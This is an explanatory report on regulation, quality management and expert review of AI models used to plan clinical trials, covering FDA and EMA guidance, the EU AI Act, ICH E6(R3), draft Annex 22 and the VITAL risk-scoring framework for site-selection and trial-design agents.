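2. **Risk-based approach:** "proportionate validation, risk mitigation, and oversight", according to the context of use and model risk.
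3. **Adherence to standards:** legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory.
4. **Clear context of use:** a defined "role and scope for why it is being used".
5. **Multidisciplinary expertise:** knowledge of both the technology and its use, throughout the life cycle.
6. **Data governance and documentation:** traceable records of data sources, processing and analytical decisions.
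7. **Model design and development practices:** sound software engineering and data fit for the purpose.
8. **Risk-based performance assessment:** tests of "the complete system including human-AI interactions".
9. **Life cycle management:** a quality management system, scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation.
10. **Clear, essential information:** plain-language accounts of the model's use, performance and limitations.

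The principle on human-centric design is too general to test a site ranking against. The principle on performance assessment is more useful for human oversight. It repeats FDA's point that a test should include the people who use the model, so a sponsor that reports only the model's AUC has not met it.

The principles are not binding, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), and EMA intends to add further guidance. They concern AI that generates or analyses evidence across a drug's life cycle. As with the FDA draft, it is unclear whether they apply to planning tools, since a site ranking produces no evidence about the drug.

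The European guidance will build on a reflection paper that EMA published in 2024 on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle. In that paper, EMA pays particular attention to uses with "high patient risk", where AI affects patient safety, and "high regulatory impact", where it substantially affects a regulator's decision. A model that helps set eligibility criteria could have both, whereas a forecast used only to set a budget has neither.

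### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, unlike the FDA draft and the joint principles, is binding law. It came into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Most of the demanding duties, including human oversight under Article 14, concern "high-risk" systems.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

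- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

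These provisions give reviewers the means to catch errors but set no minimum detection rate. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In trial planning, the sponsor or the CRO controls much of that context, such as how many sites a reviewer must check in an afternoon and whether the reviewer sees any evidence besides the ranking.

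### Why most planning tools are not high-risk

An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment, as many medical devices do. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III.

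The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Trial planning is not on the list, and software that ranks hospitals or forecasts enrolment is not normally a medical device. Simmons & Simmons conclude that most uses of AI in the life cycle of medicines fall outside the high-risk class, but add that the risks remain.

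Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) examines an exception, a system that sorts people by disease stage using biometric signals such as gait or heart rhythm. Under the Commission's draft, this system would be high-risk even in a research study. A tool that uses heart recordings to choose trial participants could therefore be high-risk, but one that uses hospital-level patient numbers to choose sites would not be.

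Under the Commission's draft, an agent that combines several functions is high-risk as a whole if one module has a use listed in Annex III. If a platform ranked sites and also sorted participants by heart rhythm, Article 14 could therefore apply to its site ranking.

Adding a human reviewer would not take such a system out of the class. Osborne Clarke explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and that human oversight is a duty that follows from classification. Under the FDA draft, by contrast, other evidence can reduce a model's influence and so its risk rating. For a sponsor working in both the US and Europe, the same extra check may lower the model's FDA risk rating but leave its European legal class unchanged.

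The Commission published its non-binding guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Misclassifying a clinical trial tool could create unnecessary compliance work or leave a gap in regulation, according to Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare*.

### The research exemption

The Act exempts AI systems built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development (Article 2(6), reproduced in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws). According to Recital 25, the exemption is meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. Under the same recital, any other AI system used in research and development remains subject to the Act.

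A university model that researchers use only to study dosing errors would probably qualify for the exemption. A commercial product that a vendor sells to sponsors for choosing sites probably would not, even though a clinical trial is scientific research, because the product also serves budgets, timelines and bids for contracts. A sponsor's in-house tool falls between these cases, and the word "sole" makes it risky to rely on the exemption. The exemption makes little difference for most planning tools, since they would not be high-risk anyway. It matters most for exceptions such as a tool that sorts participants by biometric signals.

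### The dates now in force

Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The EU said that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

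Some lighter duties already apply to systems outside the high-risk class. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the amendment removed the stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level. Users of new chatbots must also be told clearly that they are dealing with AI, which could affect an agent that answers questions from trial sites. Neither duty requires anyone to review a planning model's recommendations.

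### Should internal planning decisions have lighter rules?

The argument for light rules is that sponsors already have a good reason to check their enrolment forecasts, because they lose money and time when a forecast is wrong. Detailed documentation for every budget forecast would add work without protecting patients. The EU used similar reasoning in July when it narrowed the definition of a safety component. It warned that an unclear definition could put more systems in the high-risk class than their risks justify, and it excluded AI intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency or performance optimisation.

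Existing reviews also provide some protection. FDA and an ethics committee examine the protocol before a trial of a new drug begins, and they can object to an eligibility criterion that looks unsafe, whether a person or a model proposed it.

Planning decisions affect who can join a trial and whether it answers its research question. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug's true effect if it enrols everyone it needs. If an optimistic forecast leads the sponsor to open too few sites, and the trial stops with half the planned participants, that chance falls to about 63%. Because of an error in the sponsor's internal forecast, participants have then accepted the risks of an experimental drug in a trial that may not show whether it works.

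Site selection shows why a sponsor's own interest is not always enough to ensure that it finds errors. If a model trained on past enrolment favours large city hospitals and the trial fills on time, the sponsor has lost nothing and has no reason to look for an error. But patients near low-ranked hospitals never had a chance to join, and their doctors will have less evidence on how the drug works in people like them. Regulators and ethics committees do not normally see the sites that a sponsor rejected, so their reviews are unlikely to reveal the problem.

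The EU accepts that AI outside the high-risk class can exclude people. Its July amendment gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from using public services. The EU now allows providers and deployers of AI systems outside the high-risk class to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A sponsor may be able to use this provision to check a site ranking for bias, but the provision does not require this.

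The case for light rules is convincing for a forecast that only sets a budget. It is much weaker for site ranking and eligibility criteria, where errors can also harm participants and future patients. FDA could reflect this difference without creating a new category, because its exclusion already depends on whether a use affects safety or the reliability of results. It would need to clarify whether indirect effects count and add an example from trial planning. Until then, sponsors largely decide for themselves how closely to check a site ranking, within the general rules on trial quality.

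## How does a quality management system control a planning model?

A quality management system is the set of documented procedures, roles, checks and corrective actions that an organisation uses to control the quality of its work. For a planning model, the organisation can use the system to set which version staff may use, for which decisions and after which tests. It can also combine results from many decisions to find errors that no reviewer could see in a single score. The system works poorly when nobody collects the outcome that would show the model was wrong, for example when the sponsor never opens a hospital as a trial site. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many planning errors such a system catches.

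### What ICH E6(R3) requires

The general rules are in the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry. The guideline took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. FDA published its final version that September, according to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026).

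The guideline counts planning as part of trial conduct, so it covers site selection whatever tool the sponsor uses. It has no separate rules for AI. Sponsors should consider how each decision about a trial affects participants and the reliability of the results, and manage the risks from planning onwards.

A quality management system starts with the factors critical to quality, which are the features of a trial that matter most for protecting participants and producing reliable results. For site selection, these probably include qualified investigators with enough staff, accurate records of the main outcome, and participants who resemble the patients who will later take the drug. Enrolment matters too, but a model that predicts only enrolment does not assess these other factors.

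The sponsor then manages the risks to those factors in a cycle. In an invented trial of a heart drug, it could work like this:

1. **Identify the risk.** A site ranking may leave out hospitals that treat many older patients.
2. **Evaluate it** by its likelihood, its impact and how easily staff would detect it. This risk is hard to detect, because the sponsor gets no enrolment data from hospitals it never opens.
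3. **Control it.** The sponsor lets staff choose five of the 40 sites without the ranking. It also sets an acceptable range in advance: at least 30% of participants should be 75 or older.
4. **Communicate it.** The sponsor tells the CRO's feasibility staff about the risk and the five reserved places.
5. **Review the control.** After six months, the sponsor checks the ages of the participants so far.
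6. **Report problems.** If the share of older participants falls below 30%, the final trial report explains what happened and what the sponsor did.

Sponsors should also keep a record of the important computerised systems they use in a trial, including each system's use, validation status and responsible person. They should validate a system before using it and validate later changes according to risk. The amount of validation needed depends on the system's importance. ICH's examples of critical functions are randomisation, dosing and the collection of endpoint data, so a sponsor could reasonably argue that a site-ranking tool needs little validation if it only sorts a list that staff will check in full. That argument is much less reasonable if the tool drops hospitals before anyone has looked at them.

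A sponsor may transfer site selection to a CRO, which may license a model from a vendor that runs it on another company's servers. The sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility, and its oversight should extend to subcontractors. ICH adds that the sponsor should have access to relevant information, such as a provider's procedures and performance metrics. The sponsor should make sure the contract requires the label definition, test results and advance notice of updates, because a vendor has little reason to provide them after the sponsor has signed.

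### Patterns from manufacturing and medical devices

ICH does not explain how to validate a machine-learning model. More detailed documents exist for drug factories and medical devices. None of them governs trial planning, but a sponsor can use them as templates.

The most specific guidance is PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft on AI from July 2025 that was still not final in early November 2026. PIC/S is a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, and the annex would join the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general, is also under revision, and the 2011 version still applied in July, according to the software vendor Scilife. GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide Chapter 4, Annex 11 and New Annex 22* explains that the proposed revision would strengthen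 the rules on supplier oversight and audit trails.

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is the American counterpart for software used in making medical devices, and it explicitly includes AI tools. Under this guidance, a manufacturer bases the amount of testing on what would happen to the device if the software failed, and does no more than that risk requires. In trial planning, this approach would mean thorough tests for a tool that excludes sites and light tests for one that formats the site list.

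The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, publishes voluntary advice called GAMP. GAMP covers a computerised system from the first idea through development and operation to retirement, and ISPE's 2025 guide applies this approach to AI.

In July 2026, FDA's drug centre added a supplement on software assurance for AI to its list of planned guidance, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). The supplement would cover drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. FDA does not appear to have published it by early December, and the centre is not obliged to follow its list. It is also unclear whether "clinical investigations" will include choosing sites, because FDA's draft guidance on AI excludes operational efficiencies.

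ACRO, the CROs' trade body, has argued for that exclusion. In comments to FDA, ACRO (2023) asked the agency not to oversee AI that improves internal workflows, resource allocation, and site and patient recruitment. In the same letter, it recommended version control, change management, continuous monitoring and audits for AI in drug development. CROs therefore seem to accept most of the controls described below, but want to run them without a regulator checking.

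### One site-ranking model from purchase to retirement

Suppose the CRO in the heart trial uses a vendor's model for the site ranking described earlier, in which only the top 60 of 200 hospitals receive a questionnaire. The table shows how the sponsor's quality system applies to the model at each stage. The errors in the table come from the earlier section on how planning models go wrong.

| Step | What happens | Error it could stop | Error it would miss |
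|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | The sponsor writes that the model ranks hospitals by expected enrolment and does not forecast the trial's total | Using a sound ranking for the wrong decision | Any fault inside the model |
| Supplier assessment | The sponsor asks where the training data came from and how the vendor defined "enrolment" | Selection bias, or a label that measures the wrong thing | Faults the vendor has not noticed |
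| Validation | Staff test the model on past trials against limits fixed in advance | Poor ranking or calibration | A bad label, if the test data share it |
| Release | A named person approves one version for this trial | Use of an untested version | Errors that passed validation |
| Training | Feasibility staff learn what the score leaves out | Misreading the score | Errors that do not show in a score |
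| Access control | Only trained staff can enter data or change settings | Unauthorised changes to the inputs | Honest typing mistakes |
| Audit trail | The software logs the inputs, version, ranking and every later change | None directly, though it helps staff trace stale inputs | Every error, if nobody reads the log |
| Drift monitoring | Staff compare forecasts with actual enrolment | Drift | Good hospitals that the model ranked too low |
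| Change control | Each update waits for an assessment | New faults in an updated model | Changes the vendor does not report |
| Deviation report | A manager reports that the CRO ranked sites using an old protocol | An input error, if staff spot it before choosing sites | Errors that nobody notices |
| Corrective action | The CRO adds a check of the protocol's version number | The same input error in later trials | Errors with another cause |
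| Revalidation | Staff repeat the tests on newer trials | Drift, or faults from an update | A bad label, as before |
| Retirement | The sponsor withdraws the model and keeps its records | Continued use of an outdated model | Bad choices already made |

Many of these steps depend on a person noticing something or a vendor disclosing it. Validation, drift monitoring and revalidation instead compare the model's predictions with what happened.

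### Fixing the acceptance criteria in advance

Under draft Annex 22, an expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria, and the company approves them before testing starts. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure how well its staff do the job now.

Whether a sponsor accepts a model can depend on the measure it chooses. The Janssen myeloma model ranked sites better than past enrolment did, but its predictions of each site's enrolment were slightly less accurate than using a single figure for every site. A sponsor would therefore accept it for ranking sites but reject it for forecasting enrolment. A sponsor that sees both results before choosing a measure can pick the one that the model passes.

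The test also needs enough data. Suppose the model's 90% ranges contain a site's actual enrolment only 79% of the time, the same shortfall as in the Pfizer study. The sponsor tests 20 sites and accepts the model if at least 18 fall within their ranges. This faulty model has an 18% chance of passing, and a model with correct ranges has a 32% chance of failing. With 100 sites and a pass mark of 85, those chances fall to less than 10% and about 4%, respectively. These figures assume that sites are independent, so the test would be less informative if the sites came from the same few trials.

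PIC/S would also require companies to keep test data away from the people who train the model, and to record how often the test data has been used. Keeping the data separate is difficult with a vendor's model. The vendor may have trained it on the same past trials through work for other clients, and if it is a language model, its training data may include text about them.

Validation can only test a model against its label, so the Geneva dosing-error model would do well in a test that used its own flawed label. Draft Annex 22 suggests having several experts verify the labels independently. For a label like Geneva's, they would need to check the threshold as well as the medical terms.

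### How monitoring finds what reviewers miss

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an error of this kind in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026). A European drug company used a model to rate the risk of deviations (departures from procedure) in its factories. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the ratings by site and found that the model had always rated one site's deviations medium or low.

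The model's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words from that data, such as "sterile", were missing, the model rated deviations as low or medium risk, including some that should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed manufacturing client, and it includes no error rate. The periodic review worked because it looked at many ratings together. If a quarter of deviations should be rated high risk, a run of five with no high ratings would happen by chance 24% of the time, but a run of 20 would happen only 0.3% of the time. A reviewer who sees one rating at a time has no reason to notice either run.

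A sponsor can make the same comparison with a site ranking before the trial starts, because it needs only the rankings, not the outcomes. If no hospital outside a large city ever reaches the top 60, the sponsor should find out whether the training data included such hospitals. Under draft Annex 22, companies would similarly check whether the data going into a model still resemble the data it was meant for.

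Checking the forecasts against actual enrolment takes longer and covers fewer sites, because enrolment figures arrive months after the sponsor has chosen its sites, and only from the sites it opened. The results can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because a CRO may give more help to the sites it expects to do well.

For models that make one prediction per trial, monitoring is slower still. Suppose a model predicts that half of a sponsor's trials will succeed, but the true rate has fallen to 40%. The sponsor would need about 195 completed trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. At ten trials a year, that would take almost 20 years. A sponsor cannot rely on its own outcomes to detect drift in such a model, and would do better to pool results with other companies or test the model on public trials.

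### Finding the cause of a failure

ICH says that when a sponsor discovers noncompliance that could significantly affect participants or the reliability of the results, it should analyse the root cause, take corrective and preventive action, and confirm that the action is adequate. A poor site ranking may never trigger this duty, because opening 40 hospitals that enrol slowly breaks no rule. The sponsor therefore has to set its own threshold for an investigation, such as more than a quarter of sites having enrolled nobody after six months.

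The investigation then has to separate the model's errors from other causes of slow enrolment, such as a rival trial opening, a nurse leaving or eligibility criteria that are too strict. Sometimes the model has worked correctly on the wrong material. Kayla Britt, another consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (2026). An AI agent compares a drug batch with a current, approved document for a different strength of the product. The batch passes, and nobody in quality assurance notices the problem before approving the record.

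The company needs a check that the document matches the product, since retraining the agent would not fix this. An agent would make the equivalent mistake in trial planning if it ranked sites using an approved protocol for a different trial of the same drug. Telling reviewers to "be more careful" as a corrective action would probably not catch either mistake, because each output looks normal.

### When outputs vary between runs

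A conventional ranking model gives the same answer each time it gets the same input, but a language-model agent may not. It might rank a hospital 55th in one run and 70th in the next, so whether the hospital gets a questionnaire depends on when the feasibility lead runs the agent.

Draft Annex 22 deals with this by excluding such models from critical manufacturing uses. In less important uses, a qualified person must make sure that each output is suitable. The exclusion may not last. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and EMA held a workshop with experts on 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*.

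A sponsor that uses an agent for planning needs to validate the agent's error rate over many runs. Britt recommends recording how often each type of failure occurs during validation and using those rates as a baseline. Suppose the agent misread an eligibility criterion in 2% of test runs. Three misreadings in the next 100 runs would not be unusual. Eight would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand, so the sponsor should look for a cause.

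Repeated runs also let someone choose the result they want. A CRO that prefers certain hospitals can run the agent until those hospitals appear in the top 60. The sponsor can prevent this by deciding beforehand how many runs to do and how to combine them, and by logging every run, including those that staff discard. For example, it could run the agent ten times and use each hospital's median rank. Using the median would reduce random variation but would not correct a mistake the agent makes every time.

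### When the vendor updates the model

An update can change the ranking after the sponsor has finished its tests. Regulators of drug manufacturing prefer a "locked" model with a plan for changes agreed in advance, as Niazi (2025) explains in *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments*. A sponsor can likewise ask for a contract that requires the vendor to keep the tested version available until site selection is complete and to give notice before replacing it.

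When the vendor updates the model, the sponsor can run the old and new versions on the same past trials. If 57 of the top 60 hospitals stay the same and accuracy has not fallen, a short assessment may be enough. If 25 change, the sponsor should repeat the full validation, even if the vendor calls the update minor. New data, such as another year of insurance claims, can also alter the ranking even when the software stays the same.

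If a vendor's site-selection agent relies on another company's language model, that company may change the model without telling the vendor, the CRO or the sponsor. The sponsor can check for changes by running a small, fixed set of test cases before each use and comparing the results with earlier ones. This will reveal a large change, but it may miss one that affects only an unusual disease or country.

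### What trial monitoring catches

The best evidence on quality controls in clinical trials comes from studies of monitoring, the checks that sponsors make on sites while a trial is running. These studies did not involve planning models, but they show how much the checks find and whether more checking helps.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive visits or to monitoring matched to each trial's risks. The extensive group received about twice as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site. Independent auditors later examined 1,618 patients at 156 of the sites and found at least one major problem for 996 patients (62%). Results were similar in the two groups, which shows that the additional visits achieved little. The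 study does not show that monitoring is useless, because every site had some.

TEMPER tested whether warning signs ("triggers") in central data identified the sites with serious problems. In three cancer trials, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) paired 42 sites that had set off triggers with 42 that had not, and visited both. Their paper, *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, reports new major or critical findings at 88% of the triggered sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many findings concerned how sites asked patients to renew their consent. Without those, the figures were 86% and 60%, which suggests the triggers were of some use. But a sponsor that visited only the triggered sites would still have missed serious problems at most of the others.

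Source data verification means comparing the figures in a trial's database with the original medical records. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) analysed 1,168 trials for TransCelerate, a group of large drug companies, in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*. Sites and sponsors had corrected 3.7% of all the data after entry, but verification led to corrections in only 1.1% of all the data. The study counted only corrections, so it cannot show how many errors verification missed.

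These results apply only indirectly to planning models. A monitor can check a blood-pressure reading against the patient's record, but there is no record of how many patients a hospital will enrol next year. Monitors also look for problems during a trial, whereas the aim in planning is to catch an error before the sponsor acts on it. Auditors in these studies often found breaches of procedure, which are easier to recognise than a biased ranking.

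Given these studies, a sponsor cannot safely assume that more checking improves oversight. Having staff review each ranking twice may help as little as ADAMON's extra visits did. TEMPER gives a similar reason not to check only the outputs that a model flags as doubtful.

### Can documentation replace scrutiny?

Critics argue that quality systems reward paperwork. A company can have an intended-use statement, a validation report and a signed approval for every ranking, while nobody has seriously questioned the model. The documents may even discourage scrutiny, because a feasibility lead who sees that a model is "validated" has less reason to doubt it. Bhandari's case supports this objection, since the quality team had approved every wrong rating.

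However, the company found the error only because it had kept the ratings and somebody compared them. Records also let outsiders reconstruct a decision. Wójcik and colleagues point out that AI tools can influence how a trial is run without appearing in its protocol. If a CRO keeps no record of the ranking, an inspector who asks why a trial has no rural sites may get no answer.

Regulators have partly accepted the criticism. In its guidance on software assurance, FDA tells device makers to match their testing to the risk. RQA's *FDA guidance on Computer Software Assurance* (2026), a summary from a professional association for research quality, describes the guidance as a move away from excessive documentation.

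Reviewing a log every quarter can expose a biased model, but a form confirming that a reviewer "considered the output" shows only that someone filled it in. Under draft Annex 22, a company that tests a model less because a person will review its output should monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task. For a site ranking, the sponsor could record which sites the lead replaced, why, and how the replacements performed. If the lead has approved 30 rankings in a row without changing a site, the sponsor should find out whether the rankings needed no changes or the lead had stopped checking.

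## How can expert review be built around a model's output?

A sponsor can arrange expert review of a planning model in several ways, from a single approval at the end to separate judgements by two people. Each arrangement suits a different kind of error, and none works if the reviewer cannot see what went wrong. VITAL, the most detailed proposal for trial planning, bases the amount of checking on a risk score. Its developers have shown how to classify a tool but have not measured how many errors reviewers catch. Proposals also differ on who should be responsible for the decision.

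### Six ways to arrange the review

Regulators give little help in choosing how to structure human oversight. ACRO (2025) pointed out that FDA's draft guidance gives no examples, and asked for some. The heart trial from the previous section can serve as a test case. In that trial, a model cuts 200 hospitals to 60, and the CRO's feasibility lead then chooses 40.

An approval gate stops the work until a named person approves it. Gates are meant to catch errors that would otherwise lead straight to an action, such as contacting the wrong hospitals. If the only gate is at the final list of 40, the lead comes in after the model has dropped 140 hospitals. A single gate at the start, where the lead approves the selection criteria, leaves nobody checking how the model applies them. Using several gates solves this but takes time, since four gates with a two-day wait at each add eight working days.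 Gates also fail when the people responsible for them start approving out of habit.

Experts can save work by first checking the parts of a model's output that most affect later steps. In *Human in the Middle*, Hullings and White describe how their company, Formation Bio, reviews electronic data-collection forms drafted by a language model. Experts start with the most influential parts, such as the definitions of endpoints, and the model uses their corrections in later steps. Hullings and White give no error rates. In the heart trial, the lead could similarly check the criteria that an agent has taken from the protocol before it ranks any hospitals. Correcting a criterion then takes minutes, whereas finding the mistake in the final list means repeating the work.

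A reviewer can also rate hospitals before seeing the model's ranking. This is meant to reduce automation bias, because the reviewer makes the first rating without knowing the ranking. However, the reviewer then does the work the model was meant to save. Rating all 200 hospitals at three minutes each takes ten hours, so rating a random sample of 20 may be more realistic. The method fails if the reviewer drops the first rating as soon as the model disagrees. It also fails if the reviewer and the model both rely on past enrolment and so make the same mistakes.

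ACRO (2026) proposed a similar design in its comments on an FDA pilot programme for AI in early trials. It asked companies to document the evidence, the model's output, the reviewer's assessment, the decision and the reasoning each time they decide whether to continue or stop. It did not ask for the reviewer's assessment to come first, but a company could add that rule and use time stamps to check it.

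Two independent reviewers are meant to catch errors that one person misses through inattention or lack of knowledge. How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether both miss the same errors. If each catches half of all errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. But suppose 40% of the errors do not show in the material both reviewers receive, and each catches five-sixths of the rest. Each still catches half of all errors, but together they catch only 58%. The sponsor has paid for twice the reviewing time to raise the share of errors caught by eight percentage points. It would probably gain more by giving the reviewers different material, for example the ranking to one and only the hospitals' own records to the other. The sponsor also needs to decide in advance how to settle disagreements.

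Checking only uncertain or high-stakes cases lets reviewers focus on the errors that matter most. Hullings and White recommend full expert checks for safety data and efficacy endpoints, and more automated review for items such as internal performance dashboards. In the heart trial, the lead could check only the 30 hospitals ranked 46th to 75th, close to the cut-off for a questionnaire. This would take 90 minutes instead of ten hours. However, it would miss high-confidence errors, such as a good hospital ranked far below the cut-off.

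A committee is useful for catching errors that a reviewer from one specialism might miss. In a trial design, a statistician can check the sample size, a doctor can question the eligibility criteria, and a feasibility lead can judge whether patients will accept the visit schedule. A two-hour meeting of eight people takes 16 working hours, and there is also a wait for a date when they can meet. The committee adds little if everyone sees the same summary of the model's output, or if each member assumes that another has checked it. Structured methods for collecting expert opinion, which the next section covers, may help with these problems.

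Requiring a written reason for each override is meant to discourage careless or self-interested departures from a sound recommendation, such as adding a hospital because the CRO has worked there before. The reasons can also expose a fault in the model. If leads keep writing "new investigator, no record yet", the model may be undervaluing new sites. But the rule makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, which encourages leads to follow the model, the habit that review should counter. A lead who doubts 12 hospitals and needs five minutes to explain each override spends an hour on explanations, while accepting the whole list takes no time. A company can reduce this difference by asking for reasons for some acceptances too. ACRO's five-part record would do this, because it includes the reasoning behind every decision.

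### How VITAL works

Burugupalli and colleagues designed VITAL (Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence) for AI agents. They began with 113 sources: 72 peer-reviewed publications, 15 regulatory documents and standards, 14 preprints, and 12 industry reports, editorials and white papers. Of these, 98 discussed model drift and continuous learning, but only five discussed approval gates and limits on autonomy, which are the controls that planning tools rely on most.

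The team interviewed 18 specialists, chosen for their expertise, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The specialists thought that checking final outputs was not enough and that oversight should increase with risk. Technical staff focused more on software permissions and logs, while clinical and governance staff focused more on accountability and the evidence needed for approval. Because of how the interviewees were chosen, the interviews show what practitioners want from oversight, but not whether that oversight works.

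VITAL has four layers. For an agent that selects sites, they work like this:

1. **Frame the context and risk.** The company defines who uses the agent, which data it may use and what it must not do. It may rank hospitals but may not activate them as sites.
2. **Establish controls.** Eight requirements cover matters such as approved data sources, access to tools, change control and suppliers.
3. **Validate behaviour.** The company compares the rankings with past site selections, asks clinical operations experts to judge them, and checks whether they hold up when data are missing or contradictory.
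4. **Document the evidence.** Ten categories of record include test results, logs and the changes that would require new tests.

A model can score well in the comparison with past selections by repeating a sponsor's habits, such as always favouring large city hospitals. VITAL partly makes up for this weakness with a separate check on which regions and populations the ranking represents.

Under VITAL, a company cannot call an agent low-risk simply because a person approves its output. The company first rates the risk as if there were no human review, then tests the review as it would any other control. Burugupalli and colleagues give four reasons a review may fail: automation bias, workload, incomplete information and badly placed gates.

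### The risk score

The risk score multiplies a rating of the agent's autonomy by three other factors:

**R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact**

The autonomy rating, *A*, comes from a ten-step ladder.

| *A* | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Finds a passage in a protocol |
| 2 | Summarises | Extracts the visit schedule |
| 3 | Points out patterns | Notes that the visit schedule is intensive |
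| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Classifies feasibility risk by set thresholds |
| 5 | Recommends | Ranks candidate endpoints |
| 6 | Recommends using context | Ranks sites by location, staffing and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| 8 | Plans and acts towards a goal | Drafts responses to monitoring findings and sends them for review |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Weighs speed of enrolment against quality |
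| 10 | Changes its own decision rules | Updates its feasibility scores as it learns |

The rating should reflect both what the agent is supposed to do and what it could do if a control failed. If a site-ranking agent can also message hospitals, a company should consider a rating of 7 even if the procedure assigns that task to staff.

The other three factors raise the score when errors are harder to undo, harder to understand or more likely to affect patients.

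| Factor | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | – |
| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or contest | – |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Implications for eligibility | Direct care or safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to under 10 is moderate, 10 to under 20 is high, 20 to under 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical. The category sets the minimum evidence the company needs. Tools that affect patients also have a minimum category. A patient impact of 1.5 makes a tool at least high-risk whatever its score, and 3.0 makes it at least very high-risk.

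Burugupalli and colleagues apply the score to four uses, including site selection and trial design.

| | Site selection | Trial design |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.5: recommends sites using several kinds of data, but takes no action | 9: balances scientific, practical and patient-related goals |
| Reversibility | 1.0: staff can reject the ranking before opening a site | 1.5: a design is harder to change as work on the protocol advances |
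| Transparency | 1.25: staff can inspect the data, but the combined logic is harder to challenge | 1.5: the result depends on many assumptions and weights |
| Patient impact | 1.0: supports an internal decision before sites open | 1.5: affects eligibility, visits and access |
| Score | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 |
| Category | Moderate | Very high |

The rating for trial design is easy to justify, because a small change in the weights can reverse the recommendation. Suppose design X scores 9 out of 10 on cost and 4 on patient burden, and design Y scores 5 and 9, where higher is better. If cost counts for 60% and burden for 40%, X wins by 7.0 to 6.6. If they count equally, Y wins by 7.0 to 6.5. A committee that sees only "X is best" does not know that shifting ten percentage points of weight from cost to burden would reverse the choice. VITAL therefore includes a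 test of whether the agent presents one design as the best when the result depends on subjective weights. People must also approve the assumptions, the weights, the scenarios and the final design.

### Does site choice really have no patient impact?

The moderate rating for site selection depends on the assumption that the choice has no plausible impact on patients. That assumption is hard to defend because site choice affects who can join a trial and whether it enrols enough people.

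The assumption also conflicts with another rating in the same framework. One of the four uses is an agent that suggests ways to speed up slow enrolment during a trial, such as opening more sites. Burugupalli and colleagues rate its patient impact at 1.25 because its suggestions may affect who can join and how representative the participants are. Choosing the original sites has the same effects.

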